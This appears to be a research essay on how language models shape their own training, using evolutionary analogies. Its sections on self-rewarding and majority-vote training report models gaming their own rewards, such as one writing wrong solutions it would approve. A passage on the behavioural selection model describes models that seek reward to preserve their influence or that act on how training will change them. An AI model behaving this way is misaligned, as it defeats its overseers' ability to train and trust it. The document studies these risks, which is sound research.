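In one control, the teacher and student came from different base models, and the trait usually did not pass between them. This suggests that the lists did not contain a hidden message about owls that any model could learn.

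Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that accounts for this pattern. Suppose that the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + δ, where δ is a small difference. On any given input, their outputs differ by about Jδ, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small gradient step to imitate the teacher's outputs, using squared error, its weights change by a multiple of

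JᵀJδ

The overlap between this change and δ is a positive multiple of |Jδ|², so it cannot be negative. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers therefore moves its weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, and some of those weights may also affect the student's outputs about owls. This holds only if teacher and student start from nearly the same weights, and only for one small step, so it does not guarantee that a particular trait will transfer after long training.

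Subliminal learning complicates the idea that curators control a lineage's direction. A curator can select only on what is visible in the text, but the teacher's preference for owls passed to the student through data filtered to contain only numbers. The preference came from the teacher rather than from the student's own bias, since students trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher showed no such change. This kind of transmission occurs only between closely related models.

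### Niche construction by name

A few authors explicitly describe language models as niche constructors. Dalla Riva (2026) gives the most careful account in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, asking which facts about the world a model must learn to distinguish in training.

Dalla Riva's main theorem is that the best achievable loss always divides into an unavoidable part and a penalty for treating different situations as the same. Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be open or closed, and the next word in a text about it is "yes" with probability 0.9 if it is open and 0.1 if it is closed. A model that keeps the two situations apart has an average loss of about 0.33. A model that merges them must predict 0.5 in both, so its loss is 0.69. The difference of about 0.37 is the penalty for merging, and it acts as the pressure to keep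 the situations apart. The penalty is zero only if the training text never differs between the merged situations.

Dalla Riva then argues that populations of models meet the usual conditions for evolution by natural selection if new models inherit much of their structure from old ones, if they vary, and if people copy the more successful ones more often. In one experiment, the very small models in a population differed in how much of their training code included brackets. Dalla Riva selected for the ability to tell properly bracketed code from scrambled code. Over 25 generations, the average share of training code with brackets rose from 0.47 to 0.89.

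These results hold for a fixed environment. The theorem about loss takes the world and the training text as given, and the account of selection assumes that a model's success does not depend on which other models exist. Niche construction appears only in the paper's closing discussion, where Dalla Riva observes that models' text enters later corpora and changes what their successors must adapt to, so that models may end up faithful to a world that models partly made. Dalla Riva does not attempt to formalize this, which would require equations for how models change their environment.

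The bridge example shows what such equations would have to describe. Suppose that earlier models wrote vaguely about bridges, and that their text shifted the probabilities of "yes" from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4. The penalty for merging the two situations would fall from 0.37 to 0.02, so later models would be under much less pressure to distinguish an open bridge from a closed one. This would be niche construction in the full sense, because the earlier models' text would have caused the change. Dalla Riva's theorem gives the penalty before and after the change, but it does not predict that models will write vaguely.

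Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, also extend a biological analogy to niche construction in discussing AI agents and their deployment. They score each model for capability, trustworthiness, cost and compliance with local rules, and let each country or institution weight these differently. The best model can then differ between environments, which they call speciation. Because the models do not change the weights, the scheme describes adaptation to different niches but not how models might construct them.

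### Same individual, descendant or another species?

Whether a network has helped cause its own training signal depends partly on what counts as the same network. Dalla Riva treats each finished model as an organism, its training as development, and fine-tuning, distillation or training a successor as reproduction. This is convenient for studying populations of models, but it classes very different relationships as reproduction.

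If engineers continue to train the same weights on text that those weights produced, it is natural to describe the model before and after as one individual at two ages. A copy trained separately is more like a clone. A successor that starts from random weights and learns from a corpus containing its predecessor's text is less closely related. It inherits no weights, although its engineers may reuse the design and the training recipe. Worms inherit genes as well as altered soil, while almost everything this successor gets from its predecessor may come through its environment, the training corpus.

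Guo and colleagues started every generation from the same base model and trained it on text from the generation before. Each generation therefore inherited its predecessor's text, but not the changes that training had made to its predecessor's weights.

A model can also learn from the text of an unrelated model made by another company. The usual definition of niche construction covers this, since it includes organisms that modify each other's niches, as a beaver's pond alters conditions for frogs. But the causation is reciprocal only if the other company's model affects its own successors, either because they train on its text or because they train on text by models that learned from it. This is hard to establish on the open web, where nobody reliably records which model wrote what.

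"Species" could be defined more precisely for networks than it is in Baciak and colleagues' account. Biologists often define a species as a group of animals that can breed with one another. *From Text to Life* (2024) compares model merging, which combines several models into one, to the mixing of parents' genes, and describes how researchers study the resulting family trees. Merging by averaging weights generally works only between models with a common origin, and Cloud and colleagues found the same limit on subliminal learning. By this test, whether two models belonged to the same species would depend on whether they came from the same base, not on which markets companies had adapted them to or which corpus they were trained on.

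Comparing models with different bases can help show how a trait passed from a model to its successor. If the trait appears in any model trained on the predecessor's text, whatever its base, the text carries it, and changing the text may remove it. If the trait appears only in models that share the predecessor's base, a filter that looks for it in the text may find nothing to remove.

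## Models that grade themselves or choose behaviour for its effect on training

A model's text can shape its successors, but the people who train them usually still decide what counts as a good answer. In some training runs, the network also grades the answers. Its weights then affect both the samples and the grades, and the grades can drift away from what the designers wanted. How far they drift depends on which parts of the grading the network's later weights cannot change.

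### Written principles and self-awarded scores

Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, replaces some human judgements with a model's. People write a list of principles, for example that an answer should not help anyone commit a crime. A language model uses these principles to give feedback on answers, and the feedback trains a separate network, called a reward model, to score answers. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that this reward model then stays fixed. The written principles and the fixed reward model anchor the training, because nothing the trained network learns afterwards changes them.

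Yuan and colleagues used a judge that changed during training. They first trained a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer out of five. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them, and training made the best answer more probable relative to the worst. The updated model then wrote and scored the answers for the next round.

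After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%. But another language model decided the wins, and the model's answers had more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the gain. The model also got better at judging. It agreed with people's rankings of two answers 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%, although it had seen no further examples of judging. It improved little at mathematics and reasoning.

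This system relied on more outside inputs than its name suggests. A fixed model wrote the prompts, and another company's model helped decide when each round should stop. The scoring instructions also stayed the same throughout, and their wording greatly affected how well the model judged responses. Before any self-rewarding, it agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time under one set of instructions and 26.6% under another. Two rounds are too few to tell whether the model's verdicts would eventually have drifted.

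### Agreement as a reward

Majority voting, as in R-Zero, needs no judge, because training rewards whichever answer the model gives most often. If there are only two possible answers, A and B, and the model gives A with probability p, then in a large group of samples A earns 1 when p is above one half and 0 when it is below, and B earns the reverse. The policy-gradient signal on A's logit is therefore p(1 − p) above one half and −p(1 − p) below it. This pushes the network away from an even mixture, whereas training in Hawk-Dove pushed it towards an even mixture. The more common answer has the advantage, as the more common warning pattern does among the tropical butterflies.

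A model's accuracy can rise a lot even if its most common answer to each problem stays the same. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on seven problems out of ten. On each of the other three, it gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 80%. Its average accuracy is 48%. If it comes to give its most common answer every time, its accuracy rises to 70%, but it now always gets three problems wrong.

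He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a general version of this. If the majority answer on a problem never changes and every step makes it more probable, its probability tends to 1. They assume a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current policy. A fully optimised step then multiplies the odds of the majority answer by

e^(1/β)

With β = 1, a probability of 0.6 would rise to 0.80 and then to 0.92. Real updates move in the same direction but only part of the way each time.

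On these assumptions, the first vote determines the outcome of training. Mayr's critics would call this repeated one-way causation, because the network's later answers don't change the direction of training.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model with 7 billion weights by treating the majority answer among 32 of its own attempts at each problem as correct. The model's best score on competition problems outside its training data was about twice its score before training. With two of the three training sets, it matched a model trained on the correct answers. With the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward the model gave itself rose sharply. By the end, it produced nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem.

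A model that gives the same answer to every problem always agrees with itself, so it earns the highest possible reward. The convergence theorem does not cover this behaviour, because the majority answer to most problems must have changed during training. The behaviour is possible because the model uses the same weights for every problem, so it can learn one response in place of thousands of separate solutions.

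Shafayat and colleagues also took the votes once, from the frozen starting model, and trained against those stored answers. The model did about as well as before, and training remained stable. So the initial gain did not depend on the network continuing to influence its grades, but the collapse apparently did. Giving the same answer to every problem would have disagreed with most of the stored answers. Setting aside 1% of the problems, with correct answers, also showed when to stop training, and training on only the easiest third of the problems prevented the collapse for three full passes through them.

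### Why the gains run out

Majority voting is one of several ways to reward a model for confident answers. He et al. compared it with four rewards based on the model's own probabilities, and accuracy rose and then fell with all five. Even with the most stable settings they found, training by majority vote collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

The rewards failed in different ways. One was the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 50-token answer scores 0.005, so the model learned to write answers that were too short. Rewards for low average entropy led the model to pad its answers with repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

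He and colleagues also trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding confidence. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. Yet this could improve its answers to other problems, because becoming more decisive helps wherever the model already leans towards the right answer. When they trained the model separately on each of six problems where the most rewarded answer was mostly wrong, its answers to two unrelated problems changed from wrong to right.

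Whether majority voting helps a model depends on its earlier training. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that it improved only models with extra training in mathematics. A general model with 3 billion weights improved on science questions at first, but after 500 steps it collapsed towards a single output. Rewarding certainty about each token led to collapse in every setting they tried. He and colleagues, however, tuned each method separately and found that this reward was among the slowest to fail. Rahman and colleagues also took a model that had learned nothing from majority voting and trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on worked reasoning. After that, majority voting helped.

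A model that grades its solutions by examining them can fail in the same way as one that grades them by counting votes. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model according to its own answers to questions about its solutions. Accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would approve. Giving the evaluator the right answer for 1% of the prompts prevented this.

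*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 65% to 89% during self-play. When the same model had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate answer, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This adds no outside information, but it makes the verdict depend less on the answer being judged. It worked on problems that the judge could nearly always solve, and it did not make the model more capable. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that safeguards for voting reduce the reinforcement of mistakes, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

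### A model that writes its own lessons

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a network writes the data for its own fine-tuning. The model reads a passage and writes several self-edits, in this case lists of facts that follow from the passage. For each self-edit, a copy of the model trains on the passage and the self-edit, then answers questions without seeing the passage. Training then makes the original model more likely to write self-edits like the one whose copy did best.

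The starting model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly, and training it on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%. Adding self-edits written by the starting model raised the score to 39.7%. After two rounds of learning to write better self-edits, the model scored 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% from notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

For a set of visual puzzles, the self-edit specified how to transform the example puzzles and how to train on them, rather than supplying new text. It even set the learning rate, which engineers normally choose. The success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%, compared with 100% for the best settings people had found. However, the researchers tested only eight puzzles, chosen from those the model could solve with good settings.

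SEAL gives the network credit for its effect on its own training, though not for all of it. Let e be a self-edit and r(e, θ) the reward after a model with weights θ trains on it. The average reward is

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(e) r(e, θ)

Changing the model's weights θ affects both which self-edits it writes and how much it learns from each. Zweiger and colleagues treat the reward r as fixed when they calculate the update. Training therefore favours writing useful self-edits, but does not favour weights that make the model learn more easily from a given self-edit.

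Questions with known answers anchor SEAL's training. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could also write these questions, which would let SEAL learn from any text but remove the anchor. SEAL is also limited by forgetting. As the model worked through a series of passages and kept each change, its scores on earlier passages gradually fell. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) extends the idea by defining a self-edit as any executable procedure by which a system specifies how to change itself so that its future version does better.

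SEAL's results don't require the model to anticipate its future, even though that definition makes self-editing sound deliberate. Over the rounds, the model's self-edits became more detailed lists of simple facts. A habit of writing such lists would earn the reward even if nothing in the network represented the training that followed.

### When learners exploit their effect on their own data

SEAL's designers wanted the network to improve its own training data. Krueger and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which a learner could score better by changing its data but its designers did not want it to. They call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve the learner's score, *revealed* if the learning algorithm would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance, given enough training, and *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

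In one of their tests, a learner predicts two random numbers that average 0, so the best prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second will be exactly 0 in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting 0 for both gives an average squared error of 2 per round. If the learner instead keeps predicting 0.6 for the first number, the average error is 2.36 in the first round and 1.36 in every later round. The learner therefore has an incentive to predict 0.6, but ordinary gradient steps keep it from acting on that incentive, because each step reduces only the current error and so moves the prediction back towards 0.

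In the prisoner's dilemma against a past self, betrayal always adds 0.5 to the current round's reward and subtracts 1 from the next round's. Always cooperating averages 0 per round, and always betraying averages −0.5. Ordinary learners nearly always betrayed, as the designers wanted.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. Many learners now cooperated, especially in large populations, even when copying happened after every round, too soon for a move's later benefit to count. The likely reason is that a learner that cooperates in one round probably also cooperated in the round before, so it is now collecting the reward for that earlier move.

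Each learner's environment is the product of its own past moves, and copying selects between these learners. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners between environments, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner comes next. Similarly, beavers would gain no advantage over their neighbours by building a dam if its lake always benefited other beavers. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners, although cooperation still sometimes reached 20% in small populations with very frequent copying.

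Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move from the rewards that follow it, can also reveal the incentive without population training. Although it was set to ignore future rewards, it settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five. But the program usually repeated its previous move, so its estimates mixed up the effects of its current and previous moves.

In a simulated news service, recommending an article made readers more interested in its topic and made people who disliked it less likely to return. Every recommender changed its audience. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, the audience changed faster, and readers' interests changed more overall. Context swapping did not work well here, so a remedy that passes a simple test may fail in a more complex setting. Krueger and colleagues also note that the behaviour can still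 occur by accident when the incentive is hidden.

### Causing one's own selection and aiming at it

The cooperating learner's entire policy was a single adjustable number that set the probability of betrayal. Although this policy could not contain a plan or a representation of the next round, the learner's cooperation still helped cause cooperation to be selected.

The behavioural selection model, which AI safety researchers put forward in 2025, applies this reasoning to large networks. Its unit is a pattern of computation inside the network that affects what the network does. A pattern's influence is how much the probabilities of the network's actions would change if someone removed it. The model is a causal graph, which in its simplest form is

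pattern → action → reward → the pattern's later influence

The framework predicts that training will tend to favour patterns whose actions increase their own influence, even if they do not aim to increase it. A politician may win re-election by repairing roads, whether or not re-election was the reason for the repairs. One could test whether it was the reason by checking if the politician keeps repairing roads once repairs stop winning votes.

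Suppose training rewards a programming model for passing tests, and one of the tests is wrong. Three kinds of pattern will satisfy the faulty test: a habit of making tests pass, a pattern that works out what the grader rewards and aims for that, and a pattern that aims at some later outcome and seeks reward only because it must keep its influence until then. All three earn the same reward, while a pattern that does what the designers intended fails the faulty test and earns less. Researchers have observed models that sometimes choose how to act during training based on how it will change them.

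These patterns produce the same behaviour during training, so the reward cannot separate them, but they may lead to different behaviour afterwards. The habit has no effect when there are no tests. With a pattern aimed at reward, the model may continue to act as if a grader were present, and with one aimed at a later outcome, it may start to pursue that outcome directly. Changing an action's effects, as in Kenton and colleagues' test, could help to tell the patterns apart.

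A general aim can have an advantage over a habit, because training on many kinds of task can reinforce the same aim each time. But the aim may be very rare at first. In the two-answer calculation, a pattern that starts at 0.1% takes about nine times as long to reach one half as an equally rewarded pattern that starts at 1%. Being useful on ten kinds of task instead of one would roughly make up for this, if reinforcement on each task carried over fully to the others. It may not, so the calculation doesn't show which pattern will become dominant.

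The framework's proponents also expect real networks to fall well short of the behaviour that earns the most reward. Tendencies from earlier training persist, and the order of events in training may matter. A model penalised early for one kind of cheating may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward. Developers add another round of selection when they test a model and retrain it if they dislike the results. This can remove open reward-seeking, but it may leave in place a motivation to pass the tests.

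A 2026 clarification of the framework named reflection as its most important omission. A capable model might reason about its own goals and change them in ways that training had not rewarded. The framework's proponents accept that this could be the main influence on such models' goals. They also expect ideas to spread among models through shared memory and messages, so an idea could gain influence after training without any change to the weights.

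## Explaining a trait of such a network

Reasoning models are language models that have learned to write out their working before they answer. Partway through a problem, they often write that a result is wrong, then go back and try something else. This behavior is a good test case because researchers have looked for its causes both inside the models and in their training.

Much of this research uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A reasoning model typically writes out one combination after another until it finds one that works.

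### How a model checks

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a model with 3 billion weights on Countdown by reinforcement learning and looked for the parts that check its answers. They focused on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 put at least a tenth of their attention on the target number when the model had just found a correct combination. Turning off only three of these heads disabled the checking, so the model labelled correct solutions as wrong and kept trying combinations indefinitely.

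Part of the mechanism compares the latest result with the target. This comparison activates components in later layers that make words such as "success" more likely. Turning off those components made the model less certain but did not change what it wrote.

Lee and colleagues do not claim to have found the whole circuit. Countdown is also unusually easy to check, because the target is in the prompt. In a more general reasoning model with 14 billion weights, turning off similar heads mostly just delayed the right verdict. The model first labeled a correct solution wrong and then changed the label to correct.

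The decision to backtrack has a partly separate explanation. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama 3.1 with a version of it that had learned to reason by imitating the text of DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model. They recorded the original Llama's internal activity as it processed text just before a change of course, and subtracted its average activity. Adding the difference to the reasoning version's activity made it backtrack more, but adding it to the original's did not. Apparently, the original already represented something relevant to backtracking, and training connected that representation to the behavior.

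It is unclear what the original represented. The pattern does not simply make the word "wait" more likely, and it often appears without any backtracking. Ward and colleagues describe it as one part of an otherwise unknown mechanism. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) likewise concludes that the capacity for self-reflection develops in the first phase of training, before any reinforcement learning.

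These findings do not explain why training made the connection. In their comparison of networks with brains, He and colleagues make the same point about induction heads, which help a model continue patterns in its prompt. Researchers have argued that these heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt, but that does not explain why the heads develop during training.

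### What checking is good for

Checking could raise reward by letting the model reject wrong combinations before it submits one. Suppose each combination has a 10% chance of being right and the model has room to try six. It succeeds 10% of the time if it submits the first, but about 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶) if it checks each one reliably and stops when one works. A model that writes "let me check" but ignores the result gains nothing, because its last combination is no more likely to be right than its first.

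Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, argue that reinforcement learning produces checks that work, while imitation often produces only the wording of a check. Reinforcement learning gives a whole attempt one score, which applies equally to the solutions the model tries and to its decisions to stop or continue. Imitation spreads its corrections over all the tokens, of which there may be hundreds for every such decision. This can't be a general rule, because *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that a model can acquire efficient backtracking by imitating another model that learned it through reinforcement learning.

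The measured benefit of checking is smaller than the calculation suggests. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. Over 90% of these later passages confirmed the answer, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The passages took up 17% to 48% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) also found that rechecks overwhelmingly confirm earlier results.

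Kang and colleagues' measure starts at the first answer, so it misses errors that a model corrects before then. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in internal states instead of words. Accuracy was 34% higher when a model switched from one answer to another than when it did not. In 72% of the switches, the model abandoned the wrong option that most resembled the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. This is a correlation, but one we would expect if the models were correcting superficial first guesses.

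Measuring how much checking helps a finished model can also mislead us about how much it helped during training. In the calculation above, checking adds about 37 percentage points when one combination in ten is right, but can add at most 10 when nine in ten are right. A habit that now adds two points may have added far more when training first favoured it.

Reinforcement learning does not always make a model backtrack more. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), it left the total amount of backtracking almost unchanged but shifted it towards problems that the model could solve. An explanation of that model would therefore have to cover when it backtracks.

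### Two models under the same training

The best evidence about the history of checking comes from Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They trained two language models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with identical reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started with low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. By the end of training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama solved about 30%.

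Before this training, Qwen already checked results and backtracked much more often than Llama. It also set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target more often. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that these habits mattered.

Gandhi and colleagues therefore gave Llama the habits through a step called priming. They had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write Countdown solutions that displayed particular habits, and trained Llama to imitate about 1,000 of them. After priming with examples that included backtracking, Llama gained at least as much from reinforcement learning as Qwen had. It did equally well when all the examples displayed the habits but reached wrong answers.

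When the examples instead contained no reasoning, or only meaningless filler of the same length, Llama ended at about 30–35%, roughly where it had ended without priming. So the earlier examples had not helped by supplying right answers or by making Llama write more. When Qwen imitated examples without reasoning, it stopped exploring the habits it already had.

When the priming examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning made checking and backtracking more common, and made setting intermediate goals and working backwards rarer. Each of the latter two habits persisted, however, when the examples combined it only with backtracking. Whether a habit lasted apparently depended on which other habits were available.

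In a final experiment, the researchers trained Llama further on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text that another model had selected for these habits and rewritten. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning. The same amount of text with few signs of the habits helped little.

These were small models working on a single puzzle, and how much each habit matters probably depends on the task. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) accepts that the habits help cause successful training, and reports that problems with more possible solutions to search need examples with more backtracking. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) cites a comparison of ten base models in which longer answers and more checking did not reliably appear together, so growing answer length is poor evidence that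 a model has learned to check.

### The sentence that needs the model

Lee and colleagues started from the same Qwen model and used the same puzzle, so their findings and Gandhi and colleagues' can form one explanation of why Qwen checks:

1. Attention heads compare each result with the target, and a mismatch leads the model to try again.
2. Attempts that included checks reached the target more often, so they earned more reward.
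3. Training made checking common in Qwen but not in Llama because Qwen's own attempts already included checks that the reward could strengthen.

If the third sentence left out the model's contribution, it would read "Training with this reward makes checking common". That is false, because checking did not become common in Llama, which was trained with the same puzzles, grader and settings. The first two sentences would still be true without the model's contribution.

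Qwen contributed only by affecting which variants were available. It did not change the reward for a right answer, so its contribution resembles developmental bias more than niche construction. Priming gave Llama the variant it was missing, checking, and training then strengthened it. Llama had therefore lacked checking because it rarely tried it, not because checking would have done badly.

Qwen contributed its initial habits, but these came from earlier training on data that its makers had chosen. Gandhi and colleagues compared only starting points. They did not freeze Qwen's early version and train on its attempts alone, or train Llama on Qwen's attempts, so their results do not show how much Qwen's continuing influence on its samples mattered.

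### Do the two kinds of cause blur?

Suppose that during training Qwen writes "8*35 is 280 which is too high", tries another combination and reaches the target. The heads that compared 280 with the target are part of the remark's proximate cause. The reward then makes similar remarks more probable, so the remark is also part of the history of selection that favoured this mechanism and explains why the model checks.

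A warbler's departure has a similar double role, because leaving in time also helps the bird survive and breed. But the departure does not change the warbler's own genes, and its evolutionary effect appears only in later generations, whereas at the next update Qwen's remark changes the network that produced it. Here, some events are both proximate and ultimate causes.

The overlap does not make the causation circular, because in the unrolled graph the remark affects only later weights. Many events are effects in one explanation and causes in another.

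How a trait works and why the network has it are also different questions, and researchers answer them with different experiments. Lee and colleagues stopped the checking by turning off three attention heads, which left the model's training history unchanged. Gandhi and colleagues altered Llama's training history by priming it, then observed which habits further training strengthened. Two models can also acquire the same habit in different ways. Ward and colleagues' model, for example, learned to backtrack by imitation.

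The case against blurring how-questions and why-questions is therefore the better one, but it does not restore the rule that facts about mechanisms answer only how-questions. The third sentence of the explanation answers a why-question, and it depends on what Qwen's mechanism was already producing when training began. Similarly, the way a peahen chooses a mate helps to explain the peacock's tail.

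Haddad recommends choosing a timescale and a level of detail, which prevents some of the confusion. An explanation of one remark covers seconds and follows particular tokens and attention heads. Gandhi and colleagues' run had 250 steps, with 256 puzzles per step and four attempts at each, or 256,000 attempts in all. At that scale, it is more useful to know how the share of attempts with checks changed and how much more reward those attempts earned. Haddad adds that a more detailed explanation isn't automatically better, because detail often makes it less general.

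The timescale also affects how much credit the model gets. While Qwen writes the attempts for one step, its weights stay fixed, so no feedback is visible. Over dozens of steps, its earlier attempts shape its later ones. If the period includes its first training, its initial habit of checking is an effect of the text its makers collected. People who disagree about whether to credit the model or its makers may be describing different periods.

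### Hazelwood's dilemma in a batch

Hazelwood argues that an organism's activity is part of natural selection and so can't cause it. The argument carries over well to a single batch. Under GRPO, selection among the attempts at a problem consists of differences between their scores. A check that leads to a right answer raises that attempt's score, so changing the check already changes the differences. The rewards can't change unless the attempts or the grader change. Hazelwood applies the same reasoning to developmental bias, which is the closest parallel to Qwen's contribution.

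The argument fails between batches. Engineers can set the attempts at step 40 and step 50 independently by using a fixed set from elsewhere at step 50. In an ordinary run, the checks at step 40 can therefore help cause the differences in score at step 50 through their effect on the weights.

Hazelwood also compares selection on a single individual to a race with only one runner. This holds under GRPO, where the network would learn nothing from an attempt with no rivals because the attempt's reward would equal the group's average. But training with the basic policy gradient differs from natural selection because it needs no rivals. If the network makes a single attempt and earns a reward of 1, the update makes that attempt more probable.

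### Evolution, breeding and gradient steps

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026), in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, nevertheless argue that training a language model is literally evolution, which they define as blind variation and selection by the environment, in populations and over generations. In their account, the possible settings of the weights are the population, each gradient step is a small mutation, and the training text is an essentially static environment. They conclude that a language model's command of grammar is no evidence about whether children learn grammar or are born with it.

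Their comparison fails at several points. Unlike a mutation, a gradient step is not blind, because it is calculated to lower the loss on the current batch. Most training runs also involve only one network, and the possible settings of its weights are not a population, since they do not exist side by side, compete or leave offspring. Population-based training, in which copies of successful learners replace unsuccessful ones, fits the definition much better. The description of the environment as static fits a fixed corpus but not reinforcement learning.

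Successful attempts in reinforcement learning change weights that all answers share, rather than reproducing. Rewarding a check in one puzzle can therefore make checking more common in problems that were never part of training. By contrast, a gene variant that spreads in one species does not appear in another that faces a similar problem.

Because the score is shared, if a successful attempt contains one useful check and one pointless one, the update strengthens both. Similarly, a neutral genetic variant can spread because it lies next to a useful one on a chromosome. Over many attempts, a pointless check should gain little unless it regularly accompanies success.

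Breeding is a closer comparison. A breeder decides which animals reproduce, and the breeder's aims explain much of the direction of change. Gandhi and colleagues similarly chose the puzzles, allowed 1,024 tokens per answer, and gave 1 point for a right answer and 0.1 for the correct format. But a breeder can only choose among the animals that exist or bring in stock from elsewhere. Gandhi and colleagues did the equivalent of the latter when they primed Llama with Claude's text. Their choices explain why checking was rewarded, but not why Qwen had the habit when Llama did not.

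The engineers also never rewarded checking directly, so they were like a breeder who selects dogs only for speed and ends up with long-legged dogs. The breeder caused the long legs without choosing them, and to explain them we still have to say why they made the dogs faster.

These differences matter to anyone who borrows a result from population genetics, but they don't affect the explanation of Qwen's checking. That explanation requires only that attempts differed, that some of the differences affected the reward, and that the updates made later attempts more like the successful ones.

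### Common errors

The most common error is to explain a trait only by saying that it was rewarded. That explanation of Qwen's habit would have wrongly predicted the same habit in Llama. The remedy is to look for a second model that had the same reward but did not acquire the trait.

Researchers can also easily credit a network with what a filter did. Kang and colleagues built training sets from solutions by two reasoning models, keeping only those that ended correctly and reached the right answer more than six times along the way. A model that imitates these solutions will tend to repeat its checks, but the filter is partly responsible because it removed the solutions that stopped sooner. Researchers can detect this error by changing the filter while keeping the same generator and seeing whether the habit changes too.

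Kang and colleagues then cut the solutions short after the first answer, whether right or wrong, after the second, and so on up to the sixth. Models trained to imitate the longest versions were about 4 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later checks for only 0.3. Someone who saw longer solutions and higher scores could easily have concluded that the models had learned to correct themselves.

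Phrases that comment on a result can be mistaken for the habit of checking it. Late in training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen stopped commenting on its results and tried combinations until one worked. Counting phrases such as "too high" would wrongly suggest that it had stopped checking. Other models use such phrases but don't correct their wrong answers. A better test is whether a model abandons wrong answers and keeps right ones.

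Researchers who examine only the trained model may also wrongly credit training with a mechanism that already existed. Lee and colleagues repeated their experiment on the version of Qwen from before reinforcement learning, after showing it five worked examples. Turning off the 33 heads disrupted this version's checking too, while turning off the three had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

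Finally, an explanation of one model's behaviour may not fit another model that behaves in the same way. He et al. warn that different mechanisms can perform the same function, and different training histories can likewise produce the same behaviour. The reasoning version of Llama studied by Ward et al. backtracks because it copied DeepSeek-R1, not because backtracking earned it reward. Any such reward went to DeepSeek-R1. This difference is clear from the record of how each model was trained, but not from the behaviour alone.
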